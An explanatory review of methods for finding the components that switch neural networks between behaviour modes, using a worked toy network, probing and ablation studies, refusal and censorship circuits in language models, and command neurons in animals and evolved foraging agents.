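# Finding the components that switch a neural network between behaviour modes

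## Behaviour modes and the roles a component can play

A behaviour mode of a neural network is a lasting way of mapping inputs to outputs, so the network responds differently to the same current input when it is in another mode. A simulated agent may hurry across open ground while exploring but circle slowly while grazing, even when its view is the same. A language model may answer a question in one conversation and refuse it in another. A model solving a mathematical problem in writing may reason straight ahead for a page and then begin to backtrack. Researchers studying these switches look for the parts of the network that detect the relevant condition, start the new mode, keep it going and carry it out.

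The components that switch a network between modes are hard to find because a change of mode alters activity in many places, and most of those alterations may be consequences of the switch rather than causes. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. *Methodological Problems on the Way to Integrative Human Neuroscience* argues that no correlation between brain activity and a mental function, however strong, can by itself justify the belief that the activity produces the function, and calls that belief a metaphysical assumption. Evidence of a causal role usually has to come from changing the activity and observing the behaviour.

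### Parts of a network

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight set during training, adds up the results, and uses the sum to produce a number called its activity. Each layer takes the previous layer's activity as input. In recurrent networks, which are often used for simulated agents, units also receive activity from the previous time step, so a unit can keep itself switched on through its own earlier output.

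Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it, so the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs. Within a layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and ordinary units then process each token by itself. After the last layer, the model turns the sum into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

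A component can be a single unit, a head, a whole layer or a direction. A direction is a fixed pattern across many units that researchers treat as one variable. They project the network's activity onto the pattern to measure its strength, or add more of the pattern to change it. It is debatable whether such a variable belongs to the network or only to the analysis. In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries (2020) distinguishes a weak view, that a few shared patterns are a convenient summary of many neurons, from a strong view, that these patterns are the signal the circuit actually uses. At its most extreme, the strong view implies that a neuron that fires just before a mouse turns left is not itself tuned to "left" but only contributes most to the population pattern that means left. If so, a unit-by-unit search could miss the switch or find only a misleading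 part of it.

### When a difference in response counts as a mode

The test for a mode is to hold the present input fixed, vary the history or context, and see whether the response changes. The response is y = f(x, h), where x is the present input and h is everything that came before it. Two histories h₁ and h₂ leave the network in different modes when f(x, h₁) and f(x, h₂) differ for at least some x and the difference lasts. The second condition rules out a network that only compares each input with the previous one, because there the effect of history lasts a single step. How long the difference must last is a matter of convention.

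The line between the present input x and the history h is easy to draw for an agent with a camera, but for a language model the researcher has to choose it. A transformer computes its next token from the whole text so far, so if the entire conversation counts as x, no history remains and the model has no modes. One option is to count the latest question as x and the instructions and exchanges before it as h. An experiment that compares refusals of dangerous requests with answers to harmless ones does not yet meet the test, because the requests differ. It must either use the same request in two contexts or treat the request as history and each next word of the reply as what varies with the mode.

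An experiment on zebrafish larvae shows why it is useful to compare behaviours while holding the input fixed. In *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour*, Antinucci, Folgueira and Bianco (2019) recorded neurons in larvae while showing them small moving spots that resemble prey. The same spot sometimes set off a hunt, which begins when the larva turns its eyes inward, and sometimes did not. Some neurons responded to the spot whether or not a hunt followed, while others were active when a hunt began and responded little to the spot itself. If the experimenters had looked only at trials with a hunt, they could have taken both groups for hunting neurons.

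### Roles, and the tools for finding them

A state-encoding component is one whose activity an observer can use to identify which mode or condition holds, whether or not anything downstream uses it. The other roles are defined by their causal effect, or lack of one. A trigger starts a mode and is no longer needed once the mode is under way, while a maintainer keeps the mode going after the trigger becomes inactive. A gate controls whether, or how strongly, another pathway affects the output. An amplifier strengthens a mode signal that began elsewhere. An executor produces the mode's behaviour. A bystander's activity correlates with the mode but has no effect on it. A component may well play several of these roles at once, so finding one role does not rule out the others.

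To find out whether a part encodes the state, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the state from the part's activity. A successful probe does not show whether the network uses that information, so researchers test this with interventions. A lesion, or ablation, removes a part's contribution by setting its activity to zero or to its average. Clamping holds a part's activity at a chosen value while the rest of the network runs. Steering adds a direction to internal activity to see whether behaviour changes. Interchange, or activation patching, replaces a part's activity in one run with its activity from a matched run. Direct attribution measures how much a part's own output pushes the final answer one way, without changing the network. It ignores effects that pass through later parts.

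A component is necessary for a mode if the mode fails without the component's normal activity. It is sufficient if supplying that activity produces the mode. Both claims hold only for the conditions tested.

### A toy network

A network small enough to follow by hand makes these roles concrete. It controls an agent that can take one step towards a light (output +1), take one step away from it (−1) or stand still (0). At first the agent withdraws from the light. A taste of food puts it in approach mode, which lasts until a signal of fullness resets it. A run has 20 steps. The light, X, is on at every even step; food arrives at step 6 and the reset at step 16. The network has five parts:

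- D, the food detector, is 1 at step 6 and 0 otherwise.
- M, a self-sustaining unit, turns on when D fires and feeds its activity back to itself until the reset. It is on from step 6 to step 15.
- A, the approach unit, passes on the light in approach mode only: A = X × M.
- W, the withdrawal unit, passes on the light in withdrawal mode only: W = X × (1 − M).
- C copies M and has no outgoing connections.

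The output is Y = A − W, so the agent withdraws at steps 2 and 4, approaches at steps 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and withdraws at steps 16, 18 and 20. D is the trigger, A and W are executors, and C is a bystander. M is a maintainer, and it is also a gate because its value determines which executor the light reaches.

Suppose a researcher records every part and correlates each one with the mode, counting withdrawal as 0 and approach as 1. M and C both score 1. A scores 0.58, because the light is off for half of approach mode, and W scores −0.58. D scores only 0.23, even though it starts approach mode. D and the mode are both 1 at one step in 20, so their covariance is 1/20 − (1/20 × 1/2) = 0.025, and dividing by their standard deviations, 0.218 and 0.5, gives 0.23. More generally, if a mode lasts L steps and fills half the run, a one-step trigger's correlation with it is 1/√(2L − 1), which falls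 as the mode gets longer. For a mode of 50 steps in a run of 100, D would score 0.10.

Silencing distinguishes M from C, because only silencing M changes the agent's behaviour. If M is silenced at step 10, even for that one step, it has no activity to feed back to itself. D is quiet by then and can't turn M back on, so M stays off, and the agent withdraws at steps 10, 12 and 14, where it would otherwise have approached.

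A researcher has to vary when D and M are silenced to tell them apart. Silencing either one from the start of the run causes withdrawal at all ten lit steps. Silencing D from step 7 onwards changes nothing, because D has already had its effect by the end of step 6.

Silencing A makes the agent stand still in approach mode. It does not go back to withdrawing, because M remains on and blocks W. If the researcher silences A at steps 10 and 11 and then releases it, approach resumes at step 12 because M has held the state. By contrast, silencing M and then releasing it does not bring the mode back. Silencing W stops withdrawal and leaves approach mode unchanged.

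Another test is to force one part on for a single step, here step 3, when the light is off and no food has arrived. A pulse in D turns M on early, and the agent approaches the light at step 4. A pulse in M has the same effect, so pulses cannot distinguish a trigger from a maintainer, although late silencing can. A pulse in A moves the agent one step forward in the dark, after which it withdraws from the light as usual. A pulse in C does nothing. Combining pulses with silencing shows the order of the parts. A pulse in D has no effect when M is silent, but a pulse in M still starts the mode when D is silent, so D must act through M.

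The kind of lesion matters even here. M averages 0.5 over the run. Holding M at that average instead of at zero makes A and W equal at every lit step, so they cancel and the agent never moves, which doesn't match its behaviour in either mode.

M is both the maintainer and the gate. A slightly larger network would separate these roles by placing a relay unit G between M and the two executors, with G equal to M at each step. M is then only the maintainer, and G is the gate. If G goes silent at steps 10 and 11, the agent withdraws at step 10 but approaches again at step 12, because M stayed on throughout. A pulse in G at step 4 makes the agent take a single step towards the light, while the same pulse at step 3, in the dark, has no visible effect.

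The table lists these results and adds a row for an amplifier, which the toy network lacks. "Outside the mode" means before anything has started the mode.

| Role | Silencing from before onset | Silencing after onset | One-step pulse outside the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mode never starts | No change | Mode starts and lasts |
| Maintainer | Mode never starts, or collapses at once | Mode ends and does not return on release | Mode starts and lasts |
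| Gate | Old response persists; new one appears on release | Old response returns until release | New response for one step, if the input is present |
| Amplifier | Mode is weaker, or too weak to show | Mode is weaker until release | No effect, for lack of a signal to strengthen |
| Executor | Behaviour is missing and the other mode's does not replace it | Behaviour is missing until release | One step of the behaviour, then nothing |
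| Bystander | No change | No change | No change |

State encoding has no row because it has no causal signature: M, G and C all encode the mode perfectly.

These signatures assume that only one part fills each role. If a second food detector can also turn M on by itself, silencing only one of the detectors changes nothing. Each then looks like a bystander unless an experimenter silences both or gives one of them a pulse. If M instead needs both detectors at once, each is necessary but neither can start the mode alone.

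Direct attribution would credit A and W with the whole output and give D and M nothing, since neither D nor M connects directly to the output. The measure can miss important components in large models too. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, studied how three language models turn the detection of politically sensitive or harmful content into a refusal. He found an attention head in the middle layers that begins the process and later heads that strengthen a signal towards refusal. In one of the models, Qwen3-8B, the early head accounts for less than 1% of the output by direct attribution, and he needed interventions to find it. Frank calls this head a gate but describes it as an upstream trigger, and "trigger" is closer to the terms used here. To fully fit that term, the head would have to be unnecessary once the refusal is under way, and checking this requires a timed test.

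*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a case close to C, in a language model's internal response to questions about places that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". At layer 25, fake and real names lie 49.8 units apart along one direction, 6.9 times the average gap along 2,000 random directions, so a probe could easily tell them apart. Yet removing the component along that direction from the residual stream left the model's prediction at that layer almost unchanged, at about 99% for "Nor", the first piece of the name. The rest of the activity, much of it a copy of the name, was about 12 times as large as the removed component. The direction is therefore a bystander with respect to the predicted token, but it does not match C exactly, because it directly lowers the scores of refusal words.

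### Gating as an interaction

A gate differs from a part that simply pushes the output up or down, and a little arithmetic captures the difference. Take the input's effect on the output with the gate on, and subtract the same effect with the gate off:

I = [Y(X=1, G=1) − Y(X=0, G=1)] − [Y(X=1, G=0) − Y(X=0, G=0)]

In the toy network, the light's effect is 1 − 0 = 1 with the gate on and −1 − 0 = −1 with it off, so I = 2. A unit that adds 1 to the output whenever it is active supplies a bias and is not a gate. It may change the agent's behaviour a good deal, but the light's effect is the same with or without it, so I = 0.

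The formula implies that a gate can be detected only when it has a signal to gate. When the light is off, the output is 0 whatever G does, and an experimenter who silenced G only at odd steps would mistake it for a bystander.

The interaction I also has two limits. First, the formula is symmetrical. The gate's effect with the light on, minus its effect with the light off, is also 2, so I doesn't show which variable is the gate. G is identified as the gate because it holds its value for many steps while the light comes and goes. Second, I depends on the scale of the output. Suppose that a refusal has a logit of −4 at rest, and that a request and a context signal each add 2. On the logit scale the effects add, so I = 0. In probabilities, if the only options are refusing and not refusing, the four cases are about 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50. The request then raises the chance of refusal by 0.38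 with the context signal present and by 0.10 without it, an interaction of 0.28. Whether the context signal counts as a gate therefore depends on the scale, so a claim of gating should state which scale was used.

### The command neuron

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on animals. In 1947 C.A.G. Wiersma reported that a single impulse in any one of four giant nerve fibres makes a crayfish flip its tail and shoot away. Physiologists came to use the term "command neurons" for single cells or small sets of cells that trigger a whole natural behaviour. Researchers later applied the term to artificial networks. *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin, 2001) uses it for a single unit that switches a simulated forager's network between behavioural modes.

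As the term spread, its meaning loosened. Kupfermann and Weiss, in *The command neuron concept* (1978), complained that authors often applied it to any neuron that evoked some response when an experimenter stimulated it, whatever the cell did in normal life. They proposed to reserve the term for a neuron that is both necessary and sufficient for initiating a given behaviour. In their three tests, the experimenter records the neuron while a stimulus brings on a well-specified behaviour, removes the neuron and shows that the stimulus no longer elicits the response, and fires the neuron in its normal pattern and shows that the complete response occurs. The pattern must be normal because stimulation far beyond anything the cell does by itself might produce movements that the cell never causes in life.

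The proposal grew out of work on a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which Kupfermann and Weiss (1990) recall in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*. Stimulating the neuron never evoked a behaviour, although it had looked like an ideal candidate for a command neuron, with very extensive connections to other cells and even branches to the muscles, and some authors were calling it one. It altered activity that was already going on, and did little or nothing unless its effects combined with those of other neurons. It was therefore a gate or an amplifier, and its influence was an interaction in the arithmetic sense above.

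In the toy network, D and M both pass the three tests. The tests cover only how a behaviour begins and don't show whether it still needs the cell afterwards. To tell triggers from maintainers, a researcher also has to silence the cell after the behaviour has started.

The standard complaint about the definition is that hardly any neurons meet it. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *“Necessary and sufficient” in biology is not necessarily necessary*, attack the careless use of the phrase. By their count, as relayed in The Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018), three command neurons qualify, one each in the lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly. The Mauthner cell, which drives a fast escape reflex in fish and amphibians, does not qualify. Nature's *The phrase ‘necessary and sufficient’ blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018) reports their further point that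 such a short list has undermined the idea of command neurons.

Necessity is usually the hardest test to pass, because larger nervous systems have redundant cells. Even the crayfish's giant fibres are needed only for some escapes. A threat that builds up gradually triggers a slower, more adjustable tail flip that does not involve them. In the zebrafish, Antinucci and colleagues could start a hunt without any prey by stimulating one neuron, but only in about 20% of trials and after about four seconds. Stimulating the whole labelled population worked reliably, within about 80 milliseconds. Destroying labelled cells with a laser impaired hunting but did not abolish it. At least a tenth of the cells survived, and the experiment does not show whether these were enough or another circuit compensated. Antinucci and colleagues therefore claim a command system in a weaker sense, which requires that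 the cells be active when the behaviour occurs and that their activity can induce it. Kupfermann and Weiss had allowed for groups that pass the tests only as a whole. They distinguished "command elements", which evoke part of the behaviour alone, from "modulatory elements", which evoke nothing alone but change what the others produce.

Sufficiency has a different weakness. Grace Lindsay argues in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems* that many circumstances must come together to produce a complex behaviour, so none is sufficient alone. In fruit flies, for example, Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) found in *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control* that neurons which seemed to drive behaviours by themselves recruit networks of other neurons running from the brain to the motor circuits.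 A command-like neuron with many such partners needs them to drive the complete behaviour, and without them it produces simple, stereotyped movements.

Philosophers have a weaker notion of cause that fits such cases. *Questions on causality and responsibility arising from an outbreak of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* explains J.L. Mackie's INUS condition, which is an insufficient but non-redundant part of a set of conditions that is unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. D's firing at step 6 is an INUS condition for approach mode. It is insufficient because it also needs a working M, and non-redundant because the other conditions don't produce approach mode without it. The full set is sufficient but unnecessary, because a pulse in M would also have produced approach mode.

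In *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, Anderson and Sternberg (2019) defend the terms "necessary" and "sufficient". They argue that biologists use them as shorthand for the results of two separate experiments, one that removes a function and one that adds it, and that nobody takes them as logical definitions. A gene can be sufficient but not necessary if another gene can do the same job, and necessary but not sufficient if it works only in combination with others. Anderson and Sternberg seem to be right about the wording, but they don't resolve the Yoshiharas' concern that "sufficient" blurs a distinction, since a manipulation may be enough to trigger an effect without being enough to carry it out.

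Keeping the criteria separate also guards against reading too much into a lesion. Anderson and Sternberg compare fuel with an accelerator pedal. A car stops without either, but pressing the pedal harder makes it go faster, while adding fuel does not. Removing them would not reveal this difference. A lesion that has no effect can be just as hard to interpret. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that researchers in several studies had judged unnecessary for recalling a memory. The lesions had shown only that recall is possible without the region under specific conditions, and researchers who stopped there could have missed that activating it is sufficient for recall.

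Even when activating a population of neurons evokes a behaviour and silencing the same population blocks it, different cells within the population may be responsible for the two results. Anderson and Sternberg accept this and recommend making the claim about the population as a whole. The same caution applies to a layer, a group of heads or a direction in an artificial network, any of which may contain a trigger, a maintainer and many components that do not affect the behaviour.

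## What recorded activity can show

To find the components that control a network's mode, researchers usually start by running the network in both modes, recording every unit's activity and looking for differences. This is easy in an artificial network, because software can read every unit without disturbing the run. The recordings can reveal state-encoding components, but they can't by themselves show which of these are triggers, maintainers or bystanders.

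### Averages and selectivity scores

An event-aligned average lines up many runs at the moment of the switch and averages a unit's activity at each step before and after it. This helps with brief signals such as D's in the toy network. Over a whole run, D barely correlates with approach mode, but its aligned average peaks sharply at the switch, while those of M and C rise there and stay high. The peak blurs if the visible switch sometimes lags behind the internal one. Suppose food arrives equally often at odd and even steps. The light is off at odd steps, so when food arrives at an odd step, the agent first approaches one step later. If the runs are aligned to the first approach, D averages 0.5 at that step and 0.5 at the step before.

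In *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons while mice tasted a mixture of sugar and salt, waited about three seconds, and then licked a left or a right spout depending on which taste dominated. Because the wait varied, the researchers stretched or compressed time within each trial so that the first taste and the first sideways lick lined up across trials. They averaged each neuron's firing in bins of about 50 milliseconds and smoothed the result with a window 11 bins wide, centred on each moment. Because a centred window includes later bins, firing that begins at the lick may appear in the smoothed average up to a quarter of a second before it.

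A selectivity score gives each unit one number for how much its activity differs between two modes. Lang and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or auROC. This is the probability that a unit's activity at a random moment in one condition exceeds its activity at a random moment in the other, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and 0 or 1 means perfect separation. In the toy network, M and C score 1, A scores 0.75 and D scores 0.55.

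### Directions and probes

Other methods look for a pattern across many units. The simplest takes the average activity in each mode and subtracts one from the other:

v = mean(a | mode 1) − mean(a | mode 2)

Here a is the list of all the units' activities. The direction v includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of runs, such as topic or wording if the researcher has not matched them. It is also unreliable when the sets are small. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared a direction for politically sensitive content with one for harmful requests in the language model Yi-1.5-9B. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.83 when the harm direction was estimated from 8 pairs of prompts and 0.06 when it was estimated from 120.

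A linear probe instead learns a weight for each unit and predicts the mode from the weighted sum w·a + b. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that a unit carries information about the mode. Suppose unit 1 carries the mode plus some noise, and unit 2 carries only the same noise. The difference in means points entirely along unit 1, but the best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel the noise, so it gives them weights of equal size and opposite sign.

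Tiwari, Davis and colleagues measured how far a probe's weights diverge from what the network uses (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026). Their probe reads whether a statement is true from the activity of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer deceptively. They split the activity at one layer into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. They ranked the features twice, first by alignment with the probe and then by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each feature. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

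Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed the answer for 13 to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. The selection method explains some of the gap between shared and probe-only features, because the shared features had to rank high for sensitivity. Across five repeat runs, the gap narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9%. Removing probe-only features still reversed more answers than removing random ones, so at least some of them affect the answer.

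### Decoding the state of a foraging agent

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, applied tools of this kind to agents that change mode without being instructed to. Their simulated world, ForageWorld, is a 96 × 96 grid with patches of food, water and predators, and the agent's recurrent network has 512 units. In a new arena, the agent first explores in loops from its starting point. Later it mostly travels directly between patches it has already found.

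A regression on behaviour predicted the agent's later choices among known patches, 50 steps before each meal. Agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, their food, and they avoided patches where they had met more predators. A second regression predicted the activity of single units from the agent's position, to estimate how much of the network encodes position.

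State decoding instead estimates the agent's position from the network's activity. The decoder was trained on the first three quarters of each episode and tested on the last quarter. Using only the network's current state, it estimated the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in an article with the same title, call the prediction of future positions a strong indicator of planning.

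The network was explicitly trained to report its own position. Without that objective, position decoding fell to chance and agents did worse in large arenas, so the position code probably helps them. But retraining without the objective changes the whole network, so the comparison doesn't show whether the position-coding units in a trained agent control its behaviour. The decoders also predict position rather than mode, so a researcher looking for the switch would have to train them on whether the agent is exploring or revisiting.

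### Control tasks

A probe can succeed by learning the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that read grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and an identical probe learns to predict the tags. Accuracy on the random tags is meant to measure how well the probe can memorise. Selectivity is the difference:

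selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes were more selective on parts of speech than small neural network probes of similar accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied the idea to networks that track parity (whether a count is odd or even), training control probes on shuffled labels. It reports that the real probes reached at least 99.97% accuracy and the control probes stayed within 0.2 points of 50%.

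*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks, that random labels leave no trace in the network's activity. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Each random tag depends only on the word, and a language model's activity encodes which word it is reading, so a high control score need not come from the probe alone.

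### Four models with the same signal and different answers

Frank's single-author preprint shows that a probe's perfect score on its training prompts can mean little. Frank trained probes at several layers in each of nine language models to distinguish 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, from 24 matched controls. Every probe classified all 48 prompts correctly. Probes trained to separate food from technology also scored perfectly. In Qwen3-8B, so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, from layer 3 onwards.

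This happens because Qwen3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, so a probe has 4,096 weights but only 48 equations to satisfy, w·aᵢ = yᵢ for each prompt. As long as no prompt's activity is a weighted sum of the others', the equations have a solution for any labelling, including meaningless ones.

On prompts outside the training set, the probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50% accuracy, while those trained on the real labels scored 73 to 100% across eight models. Frank's stricter test withheld a whole topic, such as Xinjiang, and used a probe trained on the other five to classify prompts about it. The table gives the best layer's accuracy on this test for four models, alongside human ratings of how each model answered sensitive questions in Chinese. Raters could give one answer several labels.

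| Model | Probe accuracy, withheld topic | Propaganda | Accurate | Evasive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% |

The probe accuracies are nearly the same, but the networks' answers differ greatly, so detecting a sensitive topic does not determine the response. This comparison is between networks, so it does not show whether detection is a necessary trigger within each one.

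Frank's removal experiments suggest that the signal has some effect. Removing the political direction ended refusals in the models he tested, while removing unrelated directions changed little. However, the result depended on the prompts used to define the direction. Removing a direction estimated from a broader set of prompts lowered refusals in Qwen3-8B only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. Accuracy also improved less than the paper's summary implies. In the three other models combined, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32. Qwen3-8B began to give false accounts of history, substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen.

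The probe accuracies are less reliable than they look. An accuracy of 99.0% corresponds to a single misclassified prompt. Frank chose the best layer after seeing the scores, and the average across the middle layers was only 78.8% for GLM-4-9B and 83.3% for Phi-4-mini. The paper also lists 2 to 8 prompts for each withheld topic. These add up to 24 instead of 48, and no topic that small could produce the 94% reported for one of them. The main contrast still holds because even the lower figures are well above chance, but the models can't be ranked by how well they detect the topic.

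### Why a correlate may not be a cause

Even when its probe passes every control, a component can encode a mode without helping to cause it in at least four ways.

Recorded activity that predicts a behaviour may be a result of that behaviour. In the mouse recordings, Lang and colleagues could decode the animal's choice most accurately, at 81.9%, about 75 milliseconds after the first sideways lick, too late for the activity to have caused it. This problem is especially likely in language models, because each word they produce becomes part of their input. A probe trained on activity from the middle of a refusal can score well by detecting the apology a few words earlier.

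A component may also share a cause with the behaviour. The forecasts in ForageWorld could arise this way. An agent near the eastern edge of the arena can't go much further east, and agents often return to their starting point, so an agent's present position helps predict where it will be 50 steps later. Forecasts made from a network state that encoded only the present position might therefore be better than chance, even if the agent had no plan.

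Sometimes the component tracks an input that happens to vary with the condition. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for such a confound in probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will yield a correct answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far along the reasoning a state came from. One set of control probes was therefore trained on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed these controls in all 50 cases, by an average auROC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so position alone does not explain their accuracy.

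Finally, the network may not use the information in any later computation. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image and has a token for each patch of the image. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the token for a single shape with over 90% accuracy. Yet swapping that token's activity between images with different counts did not change the model's answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that sometimes named the wrong candidate in a recall task. On those trials, a probe of its last layer still recovered the right candidate 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

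### Early activity and weak correlates

Looking only at activity before the switch rules out signals that the behaviour caused, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. Suppose the toy network had another unit that responded to the smell of food one step before the food arrived and sent no output to other units. Its activity would precede approach mode on every run and predict it perfectly, but silencing it would not affect the network's behaviour.

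Huang and Chang found a similar pattern across layers. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy, but swapping the token there did not change the answer. Swapping it transferred the count only in the last layers. They tentatively suggest that later layers were still writing to the token and overwrote any value swapped in too early. In later work on the language model Qwen3-8B, Frank found that the pattern of layer contributions towards refusal is almost the same at the end of the prompt as at the first word of the reply. The signal is therefore present before the model starts to answer, but, as he notes, this does not identify the component in control.

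Recording can also miss real causes, such as a brief trigger with a correlation as weak as D's. Huang and Chang found a different kind of hidden cause in their network's middle layers, where a probe could barely read the count from a shape's token. When they copied that token from an image with two shapes to the matching position in an image with one, the answer changed from 1 to 2. A search that kept only strongly decodable components would have discarded these tokens and kept those in the last layers, which had no effect on the answer.

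### Sorting units and then silencing them

The taste experiment allows a more systematic check, because Lang and colleagues sorted the units of model networks by what they encode and then silenced each group. They could not do this in the mice, since the usual methods target neurons by their genes or connections. They built a recurrent network for each of 23 recording sessions. About 17% of the units in each network learned to reproduce the firing of recorded neurons, and the rest could take any firing pattern that helped the network choose the correct side. They set the noise level so that the networks made about as many errors as the mice.

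Units were sorted by how their responses varied across eight mixtures. "Linear" units followed the concentration of sugar or salt. "Step-perception" units changed abruptly at the half-and-half mixture, according to which taste was stronger. "Step-choice" units also changed abruptly, but according to the side of the coming lick. Error trials distinguished the two kinds of step unit, because the choice on those trials did not match the taste. Of the 3,681 units in all the networks, 43.2% fitted at least one category at some point in the trial.

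Silencing any of the three coding groups significantly reduced accuracy. Silencing the units that fitted no category had no detectable effect, even though this was by far the largest group. Of these uncategorised units, 29.4% responded to taste and 23.4% changed their activity just before the choice. An experimenter who selected units for being active just before the choice would therefore have included hundreds whose silencing had no detectable effect on accuracy.

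The sorting therefore predicted which groups mattered and, to some extent, when. Silencing the linear units reduced accuracy in the first 1.2 seconds after the taste but not in the last 1.2 seconds before the choice. Silencing either the step-choice or the step-perception units reduced accuracy only in the later period, although there were few step-perception units at any one time.

Recorded activity was a poorer guide to what each group does. The categories overlap heavily. The 1,589 coding units carry 2,815 labels, almost 1.8 each, so silencing the "linear" units for the whole trial also silenced many units that encoded perception or choice at other moments. The timed tests suffer less from this overlap because they used labels from the matching period, but one of their results is puzzling. Silencing linear units late in the trial weakened the network's choice-related activity without lowering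 its accuracy, so even activity that tracks the choice across the whole population can weaken without impairing the behaviour.

A unit must respond strongly and regularly to fit a category, so the sorting may partly have selected strong signals rather than a special kind of code. The silenced units also belonged to model networks performing a single task, and Lang and colleagues suggest that the unclassified units might matter in other taste decisions.

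### Nominating candidates and ruling out a missing signal

Recording is still a good way to decide where to intervene. In the Gemma experiment, the probe's top 100 features included 12 of the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive, about 20 times the 0.61 expected by chance. Selecting features by how active they were, as well as by their alignment with the probe, improved the list further. Removing 16 features chosen this way reversed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best aligned.

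Recording can also rule out a missing signal as the reason a network fails to respond. The probe for Qwen2.5-7B worked on the withheld topics. It should have failed there if the model produced propaganda because it could not tell sensitive questions from ordinary ones, so researchers can next examine what the model does with the signal.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum can extract, and only at the layer and token the researcher tests. Such a probe would have found almost nothing in the counting network's middle-layer tokens, yet swapping just one of them changed the answer.

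## Silencing and clamping units

Once recording has produced a list of candidates, a researcher can test each one by fixing its activity and watching the behaviour. Tests on simulated foragers gave an early and unusually clean result. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues evolved the foragers' networks in the late 1990s and published the work in 2001. The networks are tiny by present standards, so researchers could trace the switch between modes to single connections.

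### The evolved foragers

Each agent lives on a walled grid. Poison lies all over the grid, but food lies only in a zone in the south-western corner. The agent can move forward, turn 90 degrees or try to eat in each of 150 time steps, and it stays where it is when it tries to eat. Its score is the food it has eaten minus the poison it has eaten, divided by the food available, so the maximum is 1.

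The task is hard because the agent senses very little. Four probes detect whether its own cell and the three cells ahead hold anything, but they don't distinguish food from poison. A fifth probe, a kind of smell, identifies what lies directly under the agent but gives random readings when nothing is there. Some agents also had a position sensor, which gave their coordinates but not the direction they faced.

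The controllers were recurrent networks of 15 to 50 neurons, each either on or off. Simulated evolution began with 100 random networks and favoured the higher-scoring ones for 10,000 to 30,000 generations. Selection depended only on the score, which did not explicitly reward having modes, but successful agents still evolved two. In exploration mode, an agent walks in straight lines, ignores anything to its side and turns at walls. In grazing mode, it turns to inspect items on its left and right and stays within a small area. In both modes, it eats any food it steps on. Agents mostly explored outside the food zone and almost always grazed inside it.

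Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then clamped neurons and measured which mode resulted. In the successful agents, a single neuron, which they called a command neuron, set the mode. Wherever the agent stood, it explored when they held this neuron on and grazed when they held it off. In this setting, the neuron's activity is both necessary and sufficient for exploration. No neuron has to turn on for grazing to begin, because the rest of the network produces grazing whenever the command neuron is silent.

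### A map of place that came from meals

From recordings alone, the command neuron would have seemed to encode the agent's location. Averaged over thousands of runs, its activity was high away from the food zone and low inside it, whether or not the agent had a position sensor.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues moved the food zone to the middle of the northern wall. In agents with a position sensor, the neuron's map stayed where it was. These agents kept grazing in the south-western corner, where the food zone had been, and their scores fell almost to zero. In agents without the sensor, the map moved with the food, and they coped well. The researchers also tried an arena with two food zones. Agents without the sensor explored until they reached one zone, grazed there until the food thinned out, then left and found the other. Their neuron's map had two quiet areas, although they had evolved in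 arenas with only one food zone. Agents with the sensor still grazed only in the old corner.

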